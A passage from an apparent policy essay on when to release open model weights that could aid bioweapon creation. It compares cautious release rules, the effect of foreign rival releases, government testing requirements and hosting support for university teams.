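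Imagine 100 models like this one, ten of which would seriously help novices make a virus. Suppose the January tests prove this for three of the ten. A developer that releases models unless harm is shown would then release the other seven dangerous ones. Suppose that by July, trials have identified eight of the dangerous models and cleared 30 of the 90 harmless ones, leaving 62 for which the evidence is still unclear. A developer that takes reversible steps first and then publishes unless harm is clear would release those 62, including two dangerous ones. A developer that requires proof of safety would release none of the 62, and the public would not get 60 harmless open models.

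The choice between the two cautious rules depends on whether 60 useful releases are worth two dangerous ones. They might well be if the danger is ordinary fraud, but they probably aren't if the model could help start a pandemic. In that case the developer should set a stricter trigger, such as a trial large enough to rule out a doubling. With a stricter trigger, reversible steps can be nearly as cautious as withholding until safety is shown. They also let people use a hosted version in the meantime and require the developer to say what evidence would change its mind.

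A hosted version could still cause permanent harm if somebody got past its filters, but the developer can limit the biology information it offers to the public and give fuller access to laboratories it has checked.

### When a foreign developer ignores the rule

Now suppose that a company abroad publishes an equally capable model in May. If the American developer published in January, the foreign release adds little, but dangerous weights became public four months earlier than they otherwise would have. If the developer was strictly following a rule to withhold its weights until it had proof of safety, it would keep them private even though this now protects few people, because the rule doesn't account for substitutes.

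With reversible steps, the foreign release would trigger an early review. The developer would need to check whether the foreign model matches its own in biology. If it does, publishing adds little risk and gives people a choice of supplier. The four months may also have been useful, because the DNA companies could have done about 40% of their work by then, but only if the developer had told them about the problem in January.

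The foreign release should lead to a review, not automatic publication. If ten companies promise to publish as soon as a rival does, the most careless one decides for everybody, which is a form of the unilateralist's curse. A company that wants to publish also has an incentive to exaggerate how good the rival's model is. Someone outside the company should therefore compare the models, using tests chosen in January.

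A government has more options than a single company. MacCarthy would require foreign and domestic models to pass American safety tests before being sold in the United States. This could influence a company such as Z.ai, which publishes weights but also sells subscriptions. It would have little effect on a developer that wants no American customers, and Americans could still download the weights from abroad. MacCarthy accepts that the lasting solution is cooperation with China on narrow dangers that both governments fear. Biological weapons would be a good place to start, and Amodei also thinks cooperation may be possible there.

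Reversible steps are hardest for developers who can't afford to host a model. A university team that has built a protein-design model may be able to upload its weights for free but unable to afford to run a service and check its users for a year. If a government wants such teams to wait before releasing weights, it should offer to host their models.
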